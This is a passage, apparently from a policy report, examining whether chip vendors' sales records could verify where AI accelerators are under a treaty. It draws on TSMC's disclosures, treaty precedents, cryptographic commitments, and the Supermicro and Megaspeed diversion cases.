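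TSMC objected to the question about customers and promised not to reveal confidential customer information. Taiwan's government said it would support its companies if they faced unreasonable demands. South Korea's government told the United States that the request was too broad and touched on trade secrets, a particular concern for Samsung and SK Hynix.

All three companies answered by the deadline. TSMC said its answers contained no customer-specific data, and the Korean companies reportedly withheld such details too. The Commerce Department received more than 150 responses and did not force any company to hand over data. In January 2022 it reported that buyers' median stock of certain important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

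Totals like these were enough for a study of a shortage, but a treaty inspector would need the customer records that TSMC refused to give. Most of TSMC's customers design chips rather than run data centers, so their names would not show where accelerators are running, but they could reveal a designer that no one knew was making accelerators. These records would include Huawei's orders through front companies.

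A later US rule uses a different method to require more of foundries. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) calls for more reporting on newer customers that may pose a higher risk of diversion. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes quarterly reports for chip designers with interim status while they seek BIS's approval. Foundries have a strong reason to comply, because the rule presumes that the advanced chips they export are restricted data center chips, and they must overcome that presumption to ship without a license.

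In 2021, foreign companies had little to gain by naming their customers in a voluntary survey, and a lot of business to lose. When permission to ship depends on the same kind of information, a company that withholds it risks having the shipment blocked.

### Sellers and buyers in other countries

US export law covers many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and the November 2026 rule applies to covered chips even when a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made server. Section 762.7 also applies to people abroad who must keep records under the export rules. On paper, BIS can therefore ask a reseller in Bangkok for its invoices.

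Enforcing the request is harder. BIS can fine the reseller or cut off its supplies, but getting a foreign company's records may take formal cooperation between governments, as Avellar and Grunewald note. The threat of losing access to chips works best on companies that expect to buy more of them, and has little effect on a shell company set up for a single deal.

Governments have so far responded cautiously to the November 2026 rule. Singapore was studying the details (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). Malaysia told its data centers to comply, according to the title of CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The rule includes a warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tougher licensing.

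Singapore should be one of the easier places to obtain records. Traders there must keep the documents behind their import and export permits for five years, and Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary has an American parent that can presumably order it to produce its sales records. But goods that are only invoiced in Singapore may never need a permit there, so the government could lack any record of most of the trade billed through the city. The subsidiary's order files would therefore be more useful than customs records.

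The records of TSMC and the large server makers are in Taiwan. Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act allows prison terms of one to ten years for stealing trade secrets for use abroad. The act punishes unauthorized disclosure, so a Taiwanese law or court order could permit disclosures that a private employee may not make alone.

Taiwan's diplomatic status is a more awkward problem, because most states don't recognize Taiwan and it might not be able to join the treaty. The IAEA doesn't treat Taiwan as a member state either, but inspects its nuclear sites under a 1971 agreement between the agency, the United States and Taiwan. A similar agreement could cover chip factories, if China accepted it.

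**China** has the clearest legal barrier. Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. In serious cases, a company that does so can be fined up to 5 million yuan and can lose its business license. A treaty inspectorate may not count as a law enforcement body, but a Chinese company would be unlikely to risk testing that on its own.

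The same article requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests in line with China's treaties, so a treaty could create the missing approval route. But China, the state under inspection, would still decide each request, and it could delay only those that would not confirm its declaration. It would help if the treaty set a deadline and counted a late answer as an unresolved discrepancy.

Inspectors could also learn about foreign vendors' sales to China from the records that Nvidia, Samsung and SK Hynix keep outside China. These records would not help with a chip that Huawei designed, had made and sold entirely within China.

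### What companies accept under the chemical and nuclear treaties

Two US laws already require private companies to report to treaty bodies and admit those bodies' inspectors. BIS runs much of the system for industry under both laws.

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 requires chemical companies to declare certain production, processing and use, and their exports and imports of listed chemicals above set quantities. For example, a company must report exporting more than 30 tonnes a year of one of the common industrial chemicals on the treaty's third list. The US government passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate, whose teams visit some of the plants.

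If a plant owner refuses consent to a routine inspection, the government can ask a judge for an administrative warrant, which does not require evidence of a crime. The act also exempts companies' confidential information from public records requests. A company can sue the US government for damages if an international inspector's conduct causes it a loss, which gives the government a reason to supervise visits carefully.

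Congress, however, let the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, and it prohibited sending samples taken during an inspection abroad for analysis. Critics pointed out that other states could adopt the same provisions and then refuse the inspections that mattered. A chip treaty would create the same temptation if it let each state decide which customer records were too sensitive to show.

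The nuclear law is a closer match for chip sales. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access, the United States reports each export of specified nuclear equipment. The report gives the item's identity and quantity, the date, and where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use it. Exporters have to supply these details quarterly. The same form for accelerators would contain most of what an inspector needs to assign a sale to a country, although it would record the intended location and not the final one.

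The United States accepted the protocol with a national security exclusion, which lets it keep inspectors away from activities of direct national security significance and from related places and information. An equivalent exclusion for chips would cover military and intelligence computing, and probably some national laboratories.

Such an exclusion can defeat a completeness check if it has no limit. If a vendor's list contains a million chips for one country and the government excludes 20,000 of them without further explanation, the excluded chips could fill four hidden clusters of 5,000 each. A workable version might let the state conceal the addresses but require it to report the number of excluded chips, under a cap fixed in the treaty. The total on the vendor's list would still have to match the declared chips plus the excluded ones.

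These laws also took years to produce records. The chemical treaty entered into force in April 1997, but the US rules for industry did not appear until December 1999. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009. Companies sell millions of accelerators a year, so a chip treaty with similar delays would begin with a large backlog of past sales to account for. The agreement proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would depend on records of those sales. Governments could limit the loss of records by ordering vendors to preserve them when negotiations begin.

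### Why companies would object

Chipmakers have good commercial reasons to keep customer records secret. If Microsoft learned that Meta paid 8% less for the same chip, it would ask for the same discount. Nvidia's rivals could use a list of buyers and quantities to decide whom to approach. Investors could work out a company's results before it published them. Anyone who saw an AI developer's orders could tell when its next large data center will open.

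Prices are the easiest problem to solve, because inspectors can count chips without them. The vendor can remove prices and payment terms from its order records and leave the model, quantity, serial numbers, date and delivery country. An inspector who wanted to compare these records with revenue would need only quarterly totals.

Confidentiality clauses in contracts are a more serious obstacle to voluntary sharing. Many make an exception for disclosures that the law requires, so a vendor may break its contracts by volunteering its customer list but not by handing it over under a lawful order. Some companies might privately prefer to be compelled for this reason. The exception may not cover an order from a foreign body, which is another reason for each country's own government to issue the demand.

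The hardest objection is that a complete list of data centers, with the number of chips at each, would help a foreign military, a saboteur or a thief. The inspectorate would already have the addresses of the sites each state declared, so a vendor's list would add little danger for those sites. It would add the most danger for sites that the state left out, which are the ones the list is supposed to expose.

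The draft superintelligence agreement accepts that verification could leak sensitive information. The agreement would cover small buyers, because it bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Two ordinary H100 servers contain 16 chips, so a university department that bought a third would exceed that limit. Records that cover so many customers are more likely to leak than a list of a few hundred large data centers.

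### Showing less of the list

Sampling reduces what a vendor has to reveal. Testing for a 1% omission requires a sample of 299 chips, about 0.01% of a list of three million, and the vendor would disclose the customer and delivery address only for those chips. A single order can contain thousands of chips, so the inspector may learn somewhat more than the sample size suggests.

Accredited auditors could check the customer records, so that foreign officials never see the orders. Avellar and Grunewald propose that private auditors check export papers, with BIS giving them secure access to the relevant government filings. No accreditation system exists yet. For a treaty, the auditor might report only that it had traced 296 of 299 chips to the country named in the vendor's list, along with the serial numbers of the other three. The inspectorate should choose the auditor even if the vendor pays,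 because an auditor that depends on Nvidia for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

Trade law offers a good model for more direct access. When the Commerce Department investigates whether a foreign manufacturer is selling too cheaply in the United States, it asks the manufacturer for a database of individual sales, with a code for each customer. Officials may visit the company to check the database against its books. Lawyers for competing American companies can read the confidential data if they agree to a protective order that forbids them to share it with their clients. If the manufacturer refuses to cooperate, Commerce may base its decision on unfavorable information from other sources.

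Foreign exporters, including Chinese ones, go through this process because they may otherwise face a high tariff. A treaty could, on similar terms, let inspectors read sales records in a reading room but not copy them, and treat a refusal to show them as grounds for a closer investigation. Governments might also want the right to reject particular inspectors in advance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

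### Fixing a list without publishing it

Even with a reading room, a vendor that learns which chips the inspector has selected may have time to alter those records. A cryptographic commitment prevents this by fixing the whole list of records before the selection, while keeping its contents secret.

The vendor starts with a record of each chip's serial number, model and delivery country. It adds a long random number to each record and runs the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, repeating this until a single fingerprint, called the root, remains. The inspector receives only the root, which would change if even one record were changed afterward.

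When the inspector selects a record, the vendor reveals it, its random number and the neighboring fingerprints on the path to the root. The inspector recalculates the path and checks that it ends at the same root. The number of fingerprints on the path grows slowly:

fingerprints needed = log₂(number of records), rounded up

With three million records, the proof contains 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, about 700 bytes in total. It reveals nothing readable about any other chip.

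Without the random number, anyone who could guess the rest of a record could test each possible serial number against its fingerprint and recover the list. If serial numbers have 13 digits, there are ten trillion possibilities, and a computer that tested ten billion a second would get through all of them in about 17 minutes.

The vendor could also store the number of chips for each country alongside every fingerprint, and include those numbers in the next hash. The root would then fix the national totals, so a vendor that had committed to 41,000 chips for Malaysia could not later claim 36,000. The inspector could also compare the worldwide total with the vendor's revenue or with the number of dies that TSMC had made.

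A cryptographic commitment only prevents the vendor from changing the list afterward. If Nvidia left 5,000 chips out from the start, or entered a false country for them, the list would still pass the cryptographic check despite being wrong.

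## How far a vendor's own books can be trusted: the Supermicro case

A vendor's list can be wrong from the start because someone lied to the vendor, because its own staff lied, or because its systems are poor. The history of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, includes allegations of all three.

Supermicro's records cover the stage between the chipmaker and the user. Its *Form 10-K* (2025) lists factories in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and, more recently, Malaysia. Supermicro sells servers both directly and through distributors, resellers and integrators, so its books may name the final user of some servers but only a middleman for others.

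### Sales booked too early

In its first scandal, Supermicro recorded revenue too early from mid-2014 to mid-2017, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Charles Liang* (2020), an order against the company's chief executive. Near the end of a quarter, employees sent goods to outside warehouses and paid for storage until the customer was ready, or asked freight forwarders to hold the goods. Some goods were still in Supermicro's own warehouse when it recorded the sale.

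One large customer's orders specified that a sale was complete only on delivery, but Supermicro recorded more than $45 million from that customer at shipment. It also recorded more than $150 million of sales to a distributor at shipment. The distributor often paid months late because it needed money from its own customers first, so accounting rules required Supermicro to wait for payment before recording those sales.

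Supermicro corrected three years of accounts in 2019. Nasdaq delisted its shares in March of that year and relisted them in January 2020. The SEC (2020) announced a $17.5 million penalty, which the company accepted without admitting or denying the findings. Liang, whom the SEC did not charge with misconduct, agreed to repay $2.1 million in stock profits. Supermicro (2020) replied that it had already corrected its accounts and that they needed no further changes.

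The two amounts total more than $195 million. At $276,000 for a server with eight H100s, the price used earlier, that would be about 700 servers with 5,700 accelerators. The error on any one date would have been smaller, because the sales span three years. But an inspector who compared sales through June with a declaration dated June 30 could still accuse a state of hiding servers that were in a forwarder's warehouse elsewhere.

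Corrected accounts are not necessarily better for counting chips. Supermicro should have recorded revenue from the distributor's purchases when it was paid, often months after the goods had left. It wrongly used the shipping date, which was closer to when the hardware moved. An inspector should therefore take dates from delivery records, even if the auditor is satisfied with the revenue.

### The short seller's report

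In August 2024 Hindenburg Research published *Super Micro*, a long attack on Supermicro. Hindenburg was a short seller, meaning that it bet on share prices falling, and it disclosed such a bet against Supermicro. *Super Micro* draws on court files, company and customs records, and interviews with former employees.

Former salespeople told Hindenburg that staff were still pushing products onto distributors around the end of the quarter, sometimes by shipping part of an order. The company had also rehired executives who left during the earlier scandal, including co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who resigned in January 2018, returned as a consultant in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023.

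Hindenburg also questioned $983 million of payments over three years to two suppliers that Liang's brothers control. Supermicro provides components that these suppliers assemble and sell back to it. An inspector who added up all three companies' sales could count the same hardware twice, as with sales between Nvidia's subsidiaries.

The export allegations are more relevant to locating chips. Supermicro said it had stopped all sales to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and had recorded no revenue from the country since. Hindenburg reviewed more than 45,000 trade records and found that shipments of the company's components to Russia had roughly tripled. One Russian importer received at least $46.3 million of Supermicro products, first through a California distributor and later through three newly formed Turkish companies.

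Supermicro's statement and Hindenburg's finding could both be true. If Supermicro sells to a distributor in California, its books can correctly show an American sale even if the goods end up in Russia. Russian customs data can show their arrival independently of Supermicro's records. But the trade records cover many kinds of components, so they are weak evidence about AI chips in particular.

Another complaint was that Supermicro sold about $196 million of goods to a Chinese joint venture whose state-run parent is on a US watchlist. Supermicro defended the sales by saying that the venture itself was not on the list. That matters for export law, but a declaration would have to include any accelerators among those goods even if the sales were legal.

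Supermicro (2024) told customers that the report contained false or inaccurate statements and that short sellers publish such reports to push share prices down. Hindenburg's financial interest is a good reason to be cautious about its anonymous interviews, but it matters less for the trade records, which others can check.

### The auditor resigns

Supermicro missed the August 29 deadline for its annual report for the year to June 2024, according to the company's *Super Micro Computer, Inc. Announces Receipt of Non-Compliance Letter from Nasdaq* (2024). In late July, before Hindenburg published its report, Supermicro's auditor, EY, had raised concerns about governance, transparency and controls over financial reporting, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Super Micro Says Auditor Ernst & Young Resigned Amid Review* (2024).

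EY resigned in October, partway through the audit. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* quotes the resignation letter, in which EY cited new information and said it could no longer rely on what management and the board's audit committee told it. EY was also "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". According to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer's shares plunge 33% after server maker's accounting firm quits*, EY had also questioned the company's commitment to integrity and the board's independence from Liang. Capital Brief reported that Supermicro disagreed with EY's decision and did not expect to restate its accounts.

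EY's letter did not accuse the company of inventing sales or diverting servers. But auditors cannot tell from an invoice whether a salesperson made a side agreement with the customer, so they need truthful answers from management. An inspector who asked Supermicro to explain an entry in its sales list would have depended on the same managers.

On December 2, Supermicro (2024) announced the findings of a special board committee that had been reviewing these matters. According to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026), the committee found no evidence of fraud or misconduct. It reviewed 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. Dates in court records suggest that the diversion now alleged by prosecutors was going on during the review.

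Eleven exports is a small sample. If one export in twenty had been diverted and the committee had picked at random, it would have had only a 43% chance of including a diverted one. Even if none of the 11 had been diverted, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about a quarter of all the exports were. The committee may have improved its chances by choosing risky sales. But if a buyer had lied about the destination, the company's file on the sale could look normal.

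Supermicro hired a new auditor, BDO, in November, as Fortune (2024) reported, and filed the late annual report in February 2025. BDO found that the accounts followed accounting rules but gave an adverse opinion on the company's internal controls, according to the news site CFO Dive. The accounting professor Jack Castonguay told CFO Dive that such an opinion means a high risk that the company would fail to prevent or detect a serious error. It does not mean that the accounts contain such an error.

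Supermicro's controls over financial reporting were still ineffective in June 2025, according to Particle News, and it had not fixed the weaknesses by March 31, 2026, according to CFO Dive. A company with weak financial controls may still keep good serial-level records, because it needs them for warranty claims. An inspector would have to test the factory database separately.

### The indictment of March 2026

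On March 19, 2026, US prosecutors unsealed charges against three people tied to Supermicro: Liaw, by then a senior vice president as well as a director; Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that they conspired to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China without the required licenses. The alleged conspiracy began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). MCAC's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Maryland agency's copy of the announcement, mentions false documents. Prosecutors also allege that inspectors were shown substitutes for the real equipment.

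According to Converge Digest, the $2.5 billion that news reports often describe as smuggled technology is the value of the servers purchased in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that about $510 million of US-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At $276,000 per server, $2.5 billion would buy about 9,100 servers with 72,000 accelerators, and $510 million would buy about 1,850 servers with 14,800. The indictment also covers the newer B200, so many of the servers may have cost more and the true numbers could be lower.

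Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Gerut reports that the court postponed his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro for documents. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods from the United States. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but it does not settle what Liaw knew or did.

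### The company's position

Supermicro is not a defendant. Prosecutors refer only to a "U.S. manufacturer", according to Singh, Freifeld and Nellis. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls the alleged conduct a breach of company policy and says the company cooperated with the investigation. Supermicro put the two employees on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Liaw then left the board.

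A week later, *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang* (2026) described the company as an apparent victim of schemes that had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". If that is true, Supermicro could have given an inspector its customer records in good faith, and those records could still have shown the wrong destination for thousands of servers.

Supermicro (2026) announced the results of a second board inquiry in August. Outside lawyers and forensic accountants had reviewed the sales in the indictment and sales to a selection of other customers. They found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme, or that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations. The first finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left, and the second does not rule out sales through middlemen or to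 buyers who hid their purpose.

The inquiry also found no evidence that the possible diversion made earlier accounts unreliable. Supermicro dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules. The government was still investigating. The SEC had subpoenaed documents about customers, including the one in the indictment, and the company said it was still cooperating with the authorities.

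### The charges in Taiwan

Taiwanese investigators detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July 2026. On August 24 prosecutors charged nine people, two from Supermicro and one from Nvidia, with illegally exporting servers containing B300 chips, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The case is much smaller than the American one, but prosecutors gave the route of every server:

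| Alleged route from Taiwan | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia to China | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong to China | 8 |
| Never left Taiwan | 56 |

If the sales records listed each server's first foreign stop, they would show 58 of the 74 exported servers in Indonesia or Japan. If they listed all 130 servers as exports, they would include 56 that never left Taiwan. At eight chips per server, the case involves about 1,000 accelerators, too few for an inspector to be likely to notice in national totals.

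Prosecutors call the Nvidia employee, a manager also surnamed Chang, the "key figure" responsible for approving the release of the chips. If people at both companies took part in a scheme, their records could agree and still be false, so checking a server maker's records against Nvidia's might not expose it.

Supermicro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of two of its former employees. Nvidia said it would work with Taiwan to resolve the allegations.

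### What a financial audit tests

Auditors test whether a recorded sale happened, whether the amount is right and whether the revenue belongs in the period in which it was recorded. The evidence includes the order, the shipping papers, the customer's payment and sometimes a letter from the customer confirming what it owes. Auditors check samples of sales and concentrate on errors large enough to matter to investors.

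Suppose a Malaysian company buys 100 servers containing 800 accelerators for $27.6 million. The servers leave the factory on June 28 and arrive on July 6, and the buyer pays in full. The auditor may find that the server maker should have recorded the sale in July instead of June. Once the server maker changes the date, its revenue is correct. If the buyer sends the servers to China in August, the revenue is still correct, but the sales records now list the accelerators in the wrong country.

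If another 100 servers went to Texas and stayed there, but the company recorded the sale a week early, the auditor would report an error even though no chip was missing. The SEC's findings about 2014 to 2017 concern errors of this kind, and its order does not allege that anything was diverted. The sales in the 2026 indictment may be more like the first example, since the company's inquiry found no resulting problem with its accounts.

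EY's resignation was a reason to check Supermicro's records more carefully. Neither the resignation nor BDO's acceptance of the accounts was evidence of whether Supermicro's servers were in China.

Diversion can still affect a company's finances, since the government might impose a fine or a customer might cancel orders and leave the company with unsold stock. *Super Micro's export control issues* (Usvyatsky, 2026) examines reported changes to Oracle's orders, Supermicro's inventory and the risks to how Supermicro counts revenue. While its inquiry was still under way, Supermicro warned that the outcome could affect earlier results. But an auditor looking for these effects would be estimating how much money the company might lose, and could do that without locating any servers.

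### Records from outside the company

Inspectors would need records that the server maker did not write. The most useful record depends on the kind of error:

| Possible error | Record that could expose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A sale recorded too early | The carrier's proof of delivery | The carrier may deliver to a warehouse, not the user |
| A sale that never happened | Bank records of the payment | Related companies can send money in a circle |
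| Servers missing from the books | The chipmaker's allocations to the server maker | Chips bought second-hand |
| A false destination | Onward freight records, power-on data and electricity use | Chips that are in storage or offline |

An inspector can check the server maker's books against the chipmaker's allocations. If Nvidia supplied 80,000 GPUs, and the server maker recorded 68,000 as sold in its servers and 9,000 as still in stock, then 3,000 need an explanation. Some may be faulty or on their way back to Nvidia. This comparison can reveal servers missing from the books, but it can't detect servers listed under the wrong country, because the totals would still match.

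An inspector can use freight records to check both dates and quantities. A hundred servers at 130 kilograms each weigh 13 tonnes before packaging, so an air waybill for two tonnes would not match an invoice for a hundred servers. The server maker's carrier usually has records of only the first delivery, so tracing the servers further would require records from whatever carrier the buyer used next. The inspector should also get the delivery date from the carrier, because, according to the SEC's order, Supermicro had asked some forwarders to hold goods after it recorded the sale.

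Payments are good evidence that someone bought the servers, and they may show who. If a small reseller pays for $27.6 million of equipment just after receiving the same sum from a company in another country, the inspector should ask that company where the servers are. Late payments can also point to other buyers. Supermicro knew that its distributor was waiting for money from end customers, so an inspector could have asked who those customers were.

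Power-on data come closest to showing where the chips are. A GPU that contacts Nvidia's servers leaves a record, and serial checks can confirm its identity. If the operator keeps it offline, the inspector can still check the building's electricity bills. At 1,470 watts per chip, the rate in the earlier CoreWeave example, 800 H100s and their supporting equipment need about 1.2 megawatts. If the operator claims to be running all 800 but the site uses a tenth of that power, the site either has fewer chips or is hardly using them.

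Two of these records may agree only because both companies copied the address from the same customer form. The inspector should ask where each company got the address before treating the match as confirmation.

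## When the buyer on record may not hold the chips: Megaspeed and diversion to China

A vendor can correctly record a real sale and still not know where the chips are a year later. The largest disputed example is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. It was founded in 2023 and became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia within three years. US authorities suspect that some of its chips went to China without a license, which Megaspeed denies. No charges were public as of December 1, 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

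### 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 counted

Bloomberg investigated Megaspeed in December 2025, using customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of that investigation, reports that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing 136,000 GPUs, through November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

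Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's sites and cataloged servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. That leaves 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for.

The shortage of Blackwells may be larger than that. If more than half of the 136,000 GPUs were Blackwells, more than 68,000 had arrived, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand in the data centers. The counts of older models also conflict. If only a few thousand of the 86,000 GPUs Nvidia cataloged were Blackwells, around 80,000 were older models, yet Megaspeed's recorded imports included fewer than 68,000 of those. The customs records may be incomplete, "more than half" may refer to value, or the 86,000 may include Blackwells in warehouses. An inspector should compare such lists model by model, because extra older chips can offset missing newer ones in the totals.

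Nvidia said that it had also inspected warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. Its official would not say whether the chips in storage made up the difference. In mid-November 2025 the company said its visits had confirmed the GPUs were where they were supposed to be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them. If that meant 95%, 6,800 chips would still be unaccounted for. Nvidia later repeated to Tom's Hardware that it had found "no evidence of diversion" (*Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, 2025).

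Nvidia isn't a neutral inspector because it profited from the sales. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive also admitted to an affair with a woman who had run Megaspeed, which is another reason to have someone else count the chips.

Many of the unseen chips may simply be in storage until Megaspeed's data centers are ready. The company made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US licensing rule was due to take effect, and a company that buys that much hardware in a hurry may have to store it. US officials did find restricted chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center, according to a letter from Senator Cotton's office. But finding chips in boxes doesn't show whether they were meant for a data center or for a buyer in China.

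### What a customer list would have shown

Most of the first $2 billion or so of chips came from the US branch of a Chinese company under American sanctions, according to trade records in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Cotton's letter identifies the Chinese parent as Inspur, a server maker. An inspector following these chips would therefore find a different country at almost every step:

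| Record | Whom or what it names | Country it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sale to the server maker | The US branch of a Chinese company | United States or China |
| The server maker's sale | Megaspeed | Singapore |
| Customs records | 136,000 imported GPUs | Malaysia and Indonesia |
| Nvidia's site visits | About 86,000 GPUs | The countries where Megaspeed has sites |
| The cloud company's rental contracts | Reportedly Alibaba | China |

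All of these records could be accurate, and none would settle whether 50,000 chips had left for China.

Chinese demand does not by itself imply smuggling, which is why the last row matters. In *MegaSpeed*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel name the Chinese technology company Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer and describe a massive buildout across Malaysia. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad without anyone breaking US rules. Rental would explain why Megaspeed, a new company, wanted so many chips, but not why Nvidia could count only 86,000 of them.

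Nvidia's customer list would also have omitted some later shipments to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, yet customs records show another batch of Blackwells arriving around November. These presumably came from a server maker or another intermediary that already had them. A vendor can stop its own sales immediately, but it has less control over chips it has already sold to others.

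### Owners and money

Megaspeed started as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), also based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes two later sales of the company. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company that Megaspeed's founder controlled. In November 2023 that company sold it to a shell company belonging to a Singaporean, Tan Yong Pong, who became chief executive. Four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

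C4ADS also traced Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders and that its owners and operations are all outside China.

US export rules treat companies headquartered in China differently even when their data centers are elsewhere, so hidden Chinese ownership could make a sale illegal without any chip leaving Malaysia. Such ownership would affect a declaration only if the treaty assigned chips to their owner's country, because China would then be responsible for declaring them.

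The source of Megaspeed's money is also unclear. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023, then imported hardware worth about 800 times that amount. A large customer that paid in advance could explain this, as could lenders willing to rely on such a customer's contract. Culper Research, a short seller, alleges that Alibaba secretly financed the company, according to Benzinga. Culper also claims that Chinese demand, met through illegal diversion and Southeast Asian intermediaries, accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the year to January 2026. That percentage doesn't help much in counting chips in China, because demand met through intermediaries can include chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

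### The inquiries so far

The US Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of describing an open investigation into Megaspeed in a joint statement on November 17, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Commerce began the inquiry after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, American and Singaporean officials conducted an on-site check of the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

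On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, so suppliers now need a license to sell them American technology and will probably not get one. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes one of the six as a subsidiary of Alibaba. In the rule, Commerce cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion but does not say that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

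Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations over server purchases and found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense. They warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in Megaspeed. Investigations of the company and six other people continue, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the question for Singapore was whether the company had broken Singaporean law, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

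Malaysia's trade ministry was still working with customs in November 2026 to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Malaysia's permit requirement for exporting such chips may not help the investigation, because it started in July 2025 and Megaspeed had made most of its purchases by mid-May.

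The governments haven't shared much, either. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. Sales records, import records and site visit results are most useful when compared with each other, and in this case at least three governments and a chipmaker each held some of them.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could largely settle whether Megaspeed holds the chips if the firm checks serial numbers against the server makers' factory records, not just Megaspeed's own inventory.

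The census will also have to find servers that may have moved. In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres told its lenders that another tenant had taken over all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed at a Malaysian data center that was Megaspeed's largest site, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). It is unclear what happened to the servers Nvidia saw there. In late November, a second operator, DayOne, told lenders it was ending Speedmatrix's 18-megawatt lease, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

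At 1,470 watts per chip, the rate for CoreWeave's H100s, the two leases together could have powered about 59,000 GPUs. Nvidia cataloged 86,000, so even if both leases were fully in use at the time, the remaining 27,000 or so must have been at other sites or in storage.

### A single rack in Shanghai

A much smaller case began with the discovery of the hardware. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The system had 72 Blackwell GPUs, and Chinese documents indicate that it served as collateral for a loan of about $14 million, according to Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026).

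Once the server had surfaced, Gigabyte's records could be used to identify the first customer. Without the loan documents, anyone relying on those records would still have counted 72 chips in Malaysia.

### How Epoch AI estimates the total

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China and is based on two different calculations of the same quantity.

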